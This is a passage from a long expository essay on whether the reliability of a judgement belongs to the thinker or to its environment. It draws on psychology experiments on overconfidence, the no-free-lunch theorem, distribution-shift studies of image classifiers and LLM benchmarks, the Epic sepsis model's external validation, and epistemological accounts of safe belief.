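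Researchers in this tradition call a method ecologically rational in an environment if it outperforms a specified alternative there. This standard is relative, whereas Dusi requires an absolute level of success.

### Two professors

If success depends on the structure of the environment, a test that leaves out that structure can rank thinkers wrongly. *Made to Measure* (Bullock and Todd, 1999) describes two hypothetical professors who advise students choosing between job offers from two universities. Across all possible pairs of universities, the first professor is right 80% of the time and the second 70%. Students may still do better to ask the second professor if the first one's mistakes fall on the choices that come up most often or matter most.

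Suppose there are 100 pairs of universities, and ten of them account for 60% of the choices that students face. The 80% professor is wrong about all ten, and the 70% professor is right about them. The 80% professor is then right about 80 of the other 90 pairs, so she is right for 0.4 × 80/90 = 35.6% of students. Her colleague is right about 60 of the other 90, and is therefore right for 0.6 + 0.4 × 60/90 = 86.7% of students. An examiner who asked about each pair once would recommend the 80% professor, even though she is right for fewer students.

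Bullock and Todd call this frequency structure and distinguish it from significance structure, which is how much each decision matters. A peahen avoids a larger loss by correctly rejecting a poor mate than by correctly accepting a good one, since another good mate may come along. A score that counts only correct judgements gives both decisions equal weight. In the notation of expected error, frequency structure belongs in P and significance structure in the loss L.

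Bullock and Todd also say that the relevant environment for an evolved ability is the one it evolved or developed to suit, which may no longer exist. Researchers therefore have to infer past environments from present behaviour and then use those environments to explain the behaviour. Bullock and Todd accept that this is circular but consider it harmless, because each round produces new testable predictions.

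Suppose one feeding site yields food on 70% of visits and another on 30%. An animal that always goes to the better site succeeds 70% of the time. Many animals, and people in similar experiments, instead divide their visits in proportion to the yields, which succeeds on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of visits. Some psychologists have called this irrational, while behavioural ecologists look for conditions in which it would be beneficial. That search can be useful, but almost any habit would be beneficial in some imaginable environment. Someone who claims that a habit fits its environment should therefore describe the environment before checking whether the habit succeeds there.

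### Which German city is bigger?

Gigerenzer and colleagues did specify the environment in advance. Psychologists had repeatedly found that people are overconfident about general knowledge, meaning that their average confidence is higher than their share of correct answers. Gigerenzer's team suspected that the choice of questions was part of the cause. Quiz-setters like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, but almost everyone gets it wrong. Weather is usually a good cue to which of two cities is farther north, but it misleads people when quiz-setters pick the cities because they are an exception.

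They theorised that people learn the validity of cues from experience and report that validity as their confidence. Someone who relies on the football cue should then say she is about 90% sure. She will be right about 90% of the time on a random sample of city pairs, but less often if the examiner favours pairs for which the cue gives the wrong answer.

To test this, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and paired each with every other to make 300 questions. They also took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%.

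| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |

The students' accuracy was 18.8 percentage points lower on the selected questions than on the city questions, but their confidence was only 4.1 points lower. When they said they were certain, they were right 90.8% of the time on the city questions and 72.4% of the time on the selected ones. Warning half of them about overconfidence made no detectable difference. Offering a prize for the best performance, if anything, raised their confidence without raising their accuracy.

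The two sets of questions differed in subject as well as in how the researchers had chosen them. As a check, they selected 50 of the city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were overconfident on those too. Selecting questions by how many students had got them right guaranteed the lower accuracy, but the overconfidence shows that the students could not tell these city questions were harder.

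After every block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the selected questions, their estimates were off by only about one on average, although they were far too confident in their individual answers. On the city questions, they underestimated their score by about nine. Gigerenzer's team explained that people base this estimate on their experience of quizzes, which are usually full of tricky questions. If that is right, the same student draws on two different environments, cities for each answer and quizzes for the total, and each estimate is accurate only when the questions resemble the environment it is based on.

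In a second experiment, with 97 new students and 210 pairs of cities, overconfidence was about 2 to 4 points for the cities and 14 to 16 points for the selected questions.

### Chosen questions or hard questions?

Critics had a simpler explanation based on difficulty. The selected questions were much harder, and people are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) cites an experiment in which Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had the larger population. Average confidence was 75%, but only 68% of the answers were correct. The paper also examines 25 data sets based on random sampling. People were overconfident in all five where they got at most 65% right, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four where they got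 more than 78% right, by 5 points on average. So random sampling alone does not remove overconfidence, although the original theory predicted that it would.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) replied with a review of many more studies, covering 95 groups of participants who had answered selected questions and 35 who had answered representative ones. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds of question, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the representative ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. The review also mentions a 1994 experiment by Juslin that, like the German one, found almost no bias on representative questions.

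Comparing question sets of equal difficulty tests the critics' explanation. On sets where people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for representative ones. By this estimate, selecting questions increases overconfidence even when difficulty is held constant, but half of the overconfidence remains when the questions are representative.

Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence comes from how psychologists measure it. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so a group that gets half its answers right can't be underconfident on average, and a group that gets everything right can't be overconfident. A chance dip in a group's score also makes both the questions look harder and the group look more overconfident. In the data from their laboratory, each ten-point drop in accuracy went with 6.3 points more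 overconfidence. After they corrected for both problems, this fell to 2 points, which could be due to chance. Juslin had helped develop the theory they were defending, so they had an interest in the result, but the two distortions would affect anyone's data.

Brenner and colleagues raised another problem, which correcting the scale cannot solve. To draw a representative sample, someone must first decide which population of questions to represent. The German students' natural environment could be all large West German cities, the cities they had visited, or the ones that friends argue about. *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* (2017) makes the point more generally. Even if an environment has true probabilities, observers with different information will estimate them differently, and no general procedure can determine who is right. Brenner and colleagues preferred tasks that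 people face anyway. They cite studies that found overconfidence in doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recessions. No experimenter had chosen those cases, so people's confidence can be badly matched even to an environment they work in every day.

### Why induction from a few cases can work

In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), Hilary Kornblith argued that fit with the world can explain learning from experience in general, not just judgments about city size. His explanation relies on natural kinds, such as copper or tigers, whose members share many properties because some underlying structure holds those properties together.

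A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of copper can safely predict the melting point of the next, but a traveller who meets one Norwegian dentist can't conclude that Norwegians are dentists. Both inferences generalise from a single case and differ only in their subject. Psychologists had criticised people for drawing bold conclusions from tiny samples. Kornblith replied that this habit is reliable when people apply it to natural kinds and the properties that go with them, and that people tend to assume the things around them belong to such kinds. On his view, the structure of the world and the habits of the mind together make knowledge by induction possible.

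This is a good explanation of why small samples work in chemistry, and it also predicts where generalizing from a few cases will fail. The properties people associate with a nationality or profession aren't held together the way copper's are, so people who generalize about them from a few cases end up with stereotypes. Likewise, a model that predicts cancer from image quality has learned a correlation that appears in one hospital's records but has no basis in the disease.

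Kornblith's view raises the question of how minds came to suit the world. W. V. Quine had suggested in 1969 that evolution was responsible, since creatures that kept drawing wrong conclusions would tend to die before they reproduced. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay, 2023) reviews the main objection, which Stephen Stich made in the 1980s. Stich argued that evolution selects for survival rather than truth, and that an animal that is often wrong may survive better than one that is usually right.

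### The jumpy mouse

Nanay compares two mice. The jumpy one runs whenever anything approaches, even the shadow of a plane. The calm one runs only from things that smell like a cat and have whiskers. Suppose each notices 1,000 movements, ten of them made by cats. The jumpy mouse runs from 200, including all ten cats. The calm mouse runs from ten, of which eight are cats. The jumpy mouse makes 190 mistakes and the calm one only four, but two of those four are failures to run from a cat.

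The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished two senses of reliability. Cartesian reliability is the probability that something is true given that the animal believes it, Pr(p | Bel(p)). Jamesian reliability is the probability that the animal believes something given that it is true, Pr(Bel(p) | p). The jumpy mouse's beliefs about cats have a Cartesian reliability of 5% and a Jamesian reliability of 100%, while the calm mouse's score 80% on both. An animal can usually improve one only by reducing the other, and the best balance depends on its surroundings. The jumpy mouse will do better where cats are common and food is plentiful, and the calm mouse will do better where food is so scarce that running away 200 times would starve a mouse.

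Whether a system stays as reliable in a new environment also depends on the kind of reliability. The pneumonia detector described earlier has a Jamesian reliability of 90% in both hospitals, but its Cartesian reliability falls from 50% to about 8% where the disease is rarer. When only the frequency of a disease changes, a supplier can therefore quote the same Jamesian figure for every hospital, but not the same Cartesian figure. This holds only if pneumonia looks the same everywhere. If the patients in a new hospital are at an earlier stage of the disease, the detector may catch a smaller share of them, which would lower its Jamesian reliability too.

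Nanay accepts that neither sort of reliability helps an animal in every environment, but makes an exception for representations that directly guide action. To pick up an apple, an animal has to get the apple's position, size and weight roughly right, whatever else it believes about apples.

### When it pays to notice anything

Godfrey-Smith is also known for the environmental complexity thesis, which Anil Seth quotes: the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. On this view, an animal needs a mind because its world varies. But a bias like the jumpy mouse's is useful because something about the world stays the same, such as cats always being more dangerous than shadows. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine how the two ideas fit together.

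Their example is a jellyfish that can sense touch and swim away from predators. It competes with a jellyfish that senses nothing and always swims fast, which keeps it safe but wastes energy. A sensing jellyfish saves energy by staying put when there is no danger, but sometimes misses a predator. Turner and colleagues define the complexity of the environment, γ, as the average cost of fleeing needlessly divided by the average cost of missing predators, taking into account how often predators appear. It runs from near 0, where predators are nearly all that matters, to near 1, where both errors cost about the same. Sensing is worthwhile if

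γ · Pr(stay | no predator) − Pr(stay | predator) > cost of the sensor,

with the cost measured on the same scale.

Suppose the jellyfish has a poor sensor, whose signal averages only one standard deviation stronger when a predator is near. An impartial jellyfish sets its threshold for fleeing halfway between the two averages, while a jumpy one sets it much lower. The last two columns show the left-hand side of the inequality.

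| | Stays when safe | Stays when a predator is near | Gain at γ = 0.9 | Gain at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.314 | −0.101 |
| Jumpy | 24.2% | 4.5% | 0.173 | 0.028 |

In the complex environment, the jumpy and impartial jellyfish both do better than the one that senses nothing, as long as the sensor is only a small burden, and the impartial one does best. In the more regular environment, the impartial jellyfish would be better off without a sensor, while the jumpy one still gains slightly. Turner and colleagues conclude that complexity makes it easier for sensing to evolve, and that moderate regularity limits which biases can succeed but does not prevent sensing from evolving. They also find that an unreliable sensor can be worth having only if the animal compensates by trading one kind of error for the other.

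The model is deliberately simple, with animals that inherit their thresholds and learn nothing, and it treats one decision at a time. But it gives an exact case in which the environment determines whether a given way of using the same sensor helps or harms the animal.

### Three unseen cases

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a version of what became known as the no-free-lunch theorem: averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen. This seems to be the extreme case of a learner's dependence on its environment.

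Suppose a learner has studied some cases and must now answer yes or no for three new ones. The correct answers could turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right in one of these outcomes, two right in three of them, one right in another three, and none right in the last. That comes to 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct answers out of 24, or half. The total is the same whether the learner studied its cases carefully, ignored them, or always predicts the opposite of what it has seen.

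The theorem is correct, but it gives all eight labellings equal weight, which assumes that the cases a learner has seen give no information about the ones it hasn't. Suppose instead that every case so far has been a yes, and that the world is regular enough that the next three will all be yes with probability 1/2. The other seven labellings share the remaining half equally. A learner that predicts yes for all three is then right 71.4% of the time on average, and one that predicts no for all three is right 28.6% of the time.

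Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real problems are far from evenly spread across all possible problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Nearly all possible labellings of a dataset have no pattern that a short program could exploit, and fewer than one in 500 can be written as a program even ten bits shorter than the list of labels itself. The labels in real datasets are usually much more compressible. The researchers found that neural networks designed for images could compress labels from unrelated kinds of data, and that language models favour simple sequences even before training. A single preference for simplicity may therefore suit many real problems.

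This is good evidence about the problems people have worked on so far. But people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so the datasets are not a random sample of everything a learner might meet. Expecting future problems to be simple too is itself a prediction from experience, so it has the circularity that Spelda and Stritecky described.

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald gave a different reply in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). They pointed out that many standard learning methods use a hypothesis class supplied by the user as well as data. Given enough data, these methods are guaranteed to come close to the best function in that class. The theorem does not threaten this guarantee, because even the best function in the class may be poor if the class does not suit the problem. Such methods can therefore have a general justification even though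 there is none for their success rate.

### The cities make no judgements

Take-the-best works where the weights of the cues fall steeply, small samples work where there are natural kinds, and learning works where the world is regular. These cases may seem to show that reliability belongs to the environment, and that the thinker contributes little more than a tendency to follow the regularities it finds there.

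Even if the environment explains why a way of judging succeeds, it doesn't follow that the environment is the thing that is reliable. Water's resistance to movement explains why a fish has a streamlined shape, but the shape is still the fish's. The comparison has a limit, because a fish keeps its shape on land, while a judge may lose her accuracy when she moves to a different environment. That difference supports the relational view of success rates, but not the view that reliability belongs to the environment.

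In the German experiment, the same students got 71.7% of the answers right on random pairs of cities and 52.9% on the selected questions, so their accuracy depended on what they were asked. It also depended on the students, because someone who had never heard of any German city would have got about 50% on the same 300 pairs, even though the environment was equally regular for her. Both the students and the cities were necessary, but that doesn't settle how to divide the credit between them.

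The football cue's validity of 0.91 is the closest thing to a reliability that belongs to the environment alone. It was a fact about West German cities in 1988/89, and it would have been the same if nobody had ever used football to guess a city's size. But there is no answer to be right or wrong until someone who knows which cities have teams guesses that a city with a team is larger than one without.

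## What stays the same when a model meets a new environment

The German students did worse on the selected questions than on the random city pairs, but people can also get tired or try harder from one question to the next. A fixed model does neither, so when researchers run it on two sets of data, any difference in its success rate must come from the data or from chance. They have done this with thousands of models, and the results can show what stays the same when a model's environment changes.

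### A test set built twice

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne", that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, paid online workers to judge which ones belonged to each class, and kept 10,000. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, with two of the researchers doing the labelling that students had done for the original.

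Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance can't explain these drops, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. The latest models generally lost slightly less than the older ones. If the drops had come from years of tuning that fitted the models to the old test images, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had gone through the most tuning.

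Recht and colleagues suggested a simple way in which every score could fall while the order stayed the same. Suppose each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1) = 84%. The skill belongs to the model and the difficulty belongs to the test set. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number in the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every model. A fall of 0.34, chosen here to fit the results, comes close to the real scores.

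| Model | Old test | New test | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |

Recht and colleagues don't claim that this explanation is true, but it shows how both views could be partly right. A model could have the same skill in every environment, as the intrinsic view holds, but nobody could work out its accuracy from that skill without knowing how hard the images are.

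Small decisions about how the researchers selected images affected the test's difficulty. When they instead chose the ten images in each class that the largest share of workers had accepted, the models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test. Both new test sets came from the same pool of photographs, and the researchers had checked the labels by hand.

The main rebuilt test set was also harder than Recht and colleagues had intended. They had matched the old and new images by the share of workers who accepted each one, estimated from about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this creates a bias. The Flickr pool contained many unclear images, so a Flickr image that eight out of ten workers accepted was more likely to have scored that high by luck than an ImageNet image with the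 same score. When 40 new workers judged each image, they accepted the old ones 85.2% of the time on average and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for the bias left about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder pictures, which supports Recht's explanation.

### Three thousand models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, repeated the comparison with more than 3,000 models and many other changes of data. The models included neural networks and older methods such as logistic regression. For each change, they plotted every model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old, after converting both accuracies with the inverse of Φ. They measured how closely the points followed a straight line using R², which is 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear trend.

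| Change of data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to the rebuilt ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same change of cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. The best model on the old data was therefore usually among the best on the new data too. Two models can change places, as A and B do in the two clinics, but this was uncommon for these models and these changes.

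Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical example of how such lines can arise. A model has to separate two clouds of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between them by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. When each point has many dimensions, the accuracies of a simple linear model approximately satisfy

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

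If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 80% falls to 72.2%. The ranking stays the same because the direction of the shift is unrelated to any particular model's weaknesses. An adversary who knew the models could choose a direction that reduced the best model's accuracy the most.

Some ordinary changes also broke the pattern. In one test, models had to find tumours in images of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied none of their training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were right about 95% of the time on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

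### When better scores predict worse ones

The ranking of a whole group of models can even reverse in a new environment. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models to recognise what satellite images showed, using training data in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the answer. When many training labels were wrong and the models had memorised them all, those with higher accuracy on the old distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. Without the wrong labels, models that did better on the old distribution also tended to do better on the new one, and this held less strongly when the labels were noisy but the models had not memorised them all.

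Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way a model memorises wrong labels. The useful features of an image indicate the right label, so to learn a wrong one the model has to give weight to irrelevant features. Suppose a model answers correctly when its score is above zero, and the useful features add 1 to the score. The model also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of several irrelevant features, which average zero in the old environment but −0.5 in the new one. With ten such features, the average score in the new environment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still above zero. With forty, it is 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer is usually wrong.

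In the simplified experiments, a larger dataset improved accuracy on the old distribution, but it also contained more wrong labels to memorise, and accuracy on the new distribution fell. These experiments used a lot of deliberately added label noise, so they show how accuracy can rise on the old distribution while falling on the new one, but not how often this happens.

### Language models and new wordings

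Language models often meet a new environment when someone asks the same question in different words. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and on five paraphrases of each question, written by GPT-4o mini. On MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals.

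The models' order held up well here too. The researchers measured it with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. The wide range in average accuracy, from 24% (about the level of guessing) to 87%, makes this less impressive, because paraphrasing was unlikely to put a model that guesses above one that is usually right. A buyer choosing between two good models learns much less from the result. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers say the automatic paraphrases need more checking.

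A change of punctuation can lower scores more. Test prompts often begin with a few worked examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated those examples. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of character could put any of the models first. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%, so most characters lowered its score far less than the question mark did.

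Telling the model which separator to expect made it less sensitive to the choice, but larger models were not necessarily more robust. On a test of common sense, the gap between scores with the best and worst separators was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and 29.1 for the 8-billion version. Su and colleagues also cite Moritz Hardt's argument that rankings are less stable on today's broad language benchmarks than in the ImageNet era.

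There is less evidence about agents. In the desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the three agents kept their order when the desktop's appearance changed, but the gaps between them were wide and the changes were mild. Together, these results support a modest version of the intrinsic view, in which a model often keeps its rank when a change lowers its score, but they don't justify assuming that a score from one setting will hold in another.

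### A sepsis model in use

The Epic Sepsis Model uses electronic records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records company Epic fitted the first version, a form of logistic regression, to 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

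Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic and its partners had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

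At the alert level that Michigan used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of stays without sepsis. That meant about 840 correct alerts, 1,700 missed cases and 6,100 false alarms, so only 12% of alerts were correct. A program that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of stays, compared with about 80% for the model, but it would have been useless because it would have caught no sepsis cases.

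A difference in sepsis rates can't by itself explain the lower AUC, because the AUC always compares a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. Other differences between the patients may have contributed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later comparison of hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

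The two sides also defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, and the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins. The same scores can predict billing codes better than they predict the illness, so some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 may come from the difference in definitions.

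*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external tests found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The first version of Epic's model had fixed coefficients, so Epic was not refitting it for each hospital. Michigan switched this model off during the pandemic, but its low AUC came from earlier patients, so COVID-19 cannot have caused the low score.

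Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model that uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance varied widely between institutions, many alerts were false, and the researchers advised each hospital to run its own check of the model.

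The improvement can't be credited to local training alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. Still, Epic responded to a model that performed poorly at new hospitals partly by no longer using the same model everywhere. If each hospital fits the model to its own patients, "version 2" names a procedure for making models rather than a single model.

### A limit on error in a new environment

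Theory offers a limit on how badly a model can do after a move. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the best-known version in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to yes-or-no questions and a chosen class of models. If P is the old distribution and Q the new one, then every model f in the class satisfies

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + D(P, Q) + λ.

R(f, P) is the model's error rate in the old environment. To find the distance D(P, Q), we take two models from the class, compare how often they disagree with each other on P and on Q, and note the difference. D is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total that any single model in the class can achieve when we add its error rates in both environments. Let g be the model that achieves it. The proof takes three steps:

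1. If f is wrong about a new case, then either g is wrong too or f and g disagree. So R(f, Q) is at most g's error rate on Q plus the rate at which f and g disagree there.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on Q at most D(P, Q) more often than on P.
3. If they disagree on an old case, at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree on P at most as often as the sum of their error rates there.

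Adding these up gives f's old error rate, the distance, and g's two error rates, which are λ.

None of the three terms describes the model alone. The old error rate depends on both the model and the old environment. D depends on the class of models and the inputs in both environments, but not on the right answers. λ depends on the class and on the right answers in both environments. If the same scan has opposite correct diagnoses in two clinics, no model can do well in both, and λ is large even when the clinics' scans look identical.

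Suppose the class contains only models A and B, and their errors are independent within each kind of scan. They then disagree on 25.1% of scans in clinic 1 and 39.8% in clinic 2, so D is 14.7%. B has the lower total error across the two clinics, 20% in each, so λ is 40%.

| | Error in clinic 1 | Limit for clinic 2 | Actual error in clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.5% | 63.2% | 33% |
| Model B | 20% | 74.7% | 20% |

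Both limits are correct but too loose to be useful. They also rank A above B, although B is better in clinic 2. D and λ are the same for every model in the class, so the formula always ranks models by their old error rates and will misrank any two models whose order reverses in the new environment.

Other limits use different distances. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) mentions the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases. Between the two clinics it is 70 points, the difference in their share of common cases, while A's accuracy falls by only 24.5 points. Miller and colleagues point out that such limits can make the new accuracy predictable only by forcing it close to the old one. In their experiments, the new accuracy was often much lower but still predictable. The limits therefore leave out whatever makes one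 model more accurate in a new environment than another with the same test score.

### Two ways to recognise a gull

Sometimes the difference is that one model has learned a shortcut, which Grote and colleagues describe as an association that helps predict the answer but does not hold in other settings. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia model that used hooks at the edges of X-ray images. Another example is a bird classifier that uses background water as a sign of gulls.

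Suppose a collection of photographs is half gulls and half warblers, with 95% of the gulls over water and 95% of the warblers over land. One model classifies the photographs using only the background, and another uses only the bird and is right 95% of the time on any background. Both score 95%, and testing them on more photographs from the same collection would not reveal the difference. In a zoo where each kind of bird appears against water half the time, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% while the second's stays at 95%.

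Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. The researchers trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, which determines arbitrary details of training such as the starting values. The models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test but differed much more on tests that imitated conditions in use, such as eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

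The two bird classifiers differ internally before anyone takes them to the zoo, and that difference explains what happens there. This counts against the relational view that nothing can be said about a model beyond its reliability in one named environment. But whether the difference matters depends on where people use the classifiers. If gulls were always over water and warblers always over land, the classifier that relied on backgrounds would be more accurate.

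### What an agent must learn to handle every shift

If shortcuts make a model fail when its environment changes, a model that copes with enough changes should need more than shortcuts. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what affects what in its environment and with what probabilities.

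They measure how well the agent does by its regret, which is the best average payoff anyone could achieve in an environment minus the average payoff the agent achieves. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that affects its payoff directly but does not change anything else that the payoff depends on.
- No single way of deciding is best in every environment.
- The shifts include every change to the value of one variable that doesn't depend on the other variables, as well as random mixtures of such changes.
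- For each shift, the agent has a way of deciding that has low regret.

The result then holds for almost all environments, leaving out those in which the probabilities happen to cancel exactly.

In the proof, we work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent decides whether to treat a patient. It earns 1 for treating someone who is ill or leaving a healthy person alone, and 0 otherwise, so it should treat when the probability of illness is above 50%. Now suppose a shift makes a random share q of patients ill and leaves the others as they were. If the original probability of illness was p, the new one is q + (1 − q)p. If an agent with no regret starts treating patients when q reaches 40%, then 0.4 + 0.6p = 0.5, so p is about 17%. If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, we can conclude from the same switch only that p is between about 8% and 25%. The causal model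 we can recover becomes less exact as the regret grows.

Other shifts distinguish causation from correlation. If dust makes everyone cough, the probability of illness does not change, and a low-regret agent must not start treating everyone who coughs. If everyone comes into contact with the germ, the probability of illness rises and the agent must respond. An agent that had learned only that coughs and illness go together would get one of these cases wrong.

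This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that something inside a model explains why it works in new environments, but it has limits. The theorem lets the agent change how it decides for each shift, so it doesn't cover a fixed model that gets no sign that its environment has changed. The theorem's first assumption excludes most of what software agents do, since booking a flight or deleting a file changes what happens next. The theorem also requires far more shifts than any real test covers, and a model that only needs to work in three hospitals might manage with a shortcut that holds in all three. Finally, a causal model is only useful if it is correct about the environments in question.

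### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

A model that relies on a shortcut may still be right nearly all the time where people use it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that this reliability isn't enough for trust, because a reliable model can give its users true beliefs without giving them knowledge. His main example comes from DeGrave and colleagues' study of models that detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The negative images came from one dataset and the positive ones from another, and the two datasets differed in the amount of space above patients' shoulders. A model could use that space to help tell positive images from negative ones.

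Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief but doesn't know the time. Similarly, a court can't tell whether a company's bus caused a crash just from the fact that the company runs 80% of the city's buses. Vandenburgh thinks some model outputs are like this. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, a program that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time, but its answer doesn't depend on the patient.

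His account of what is missing uses a condition philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all the similar situations where the person would still hold it. A Covid model that relies on the space above the shoulders might have diagnosed a healthy person with Covid if that person had stood slightly differently, so even its correct diagnoses may be unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues tested something similar by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images, and the models did worse.

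A model can be safe even if irrelevant features affect its calculations. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant number that is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if the result is above 0.5. The value of y affects the calculation, but the answer is always right, so the program is safe.

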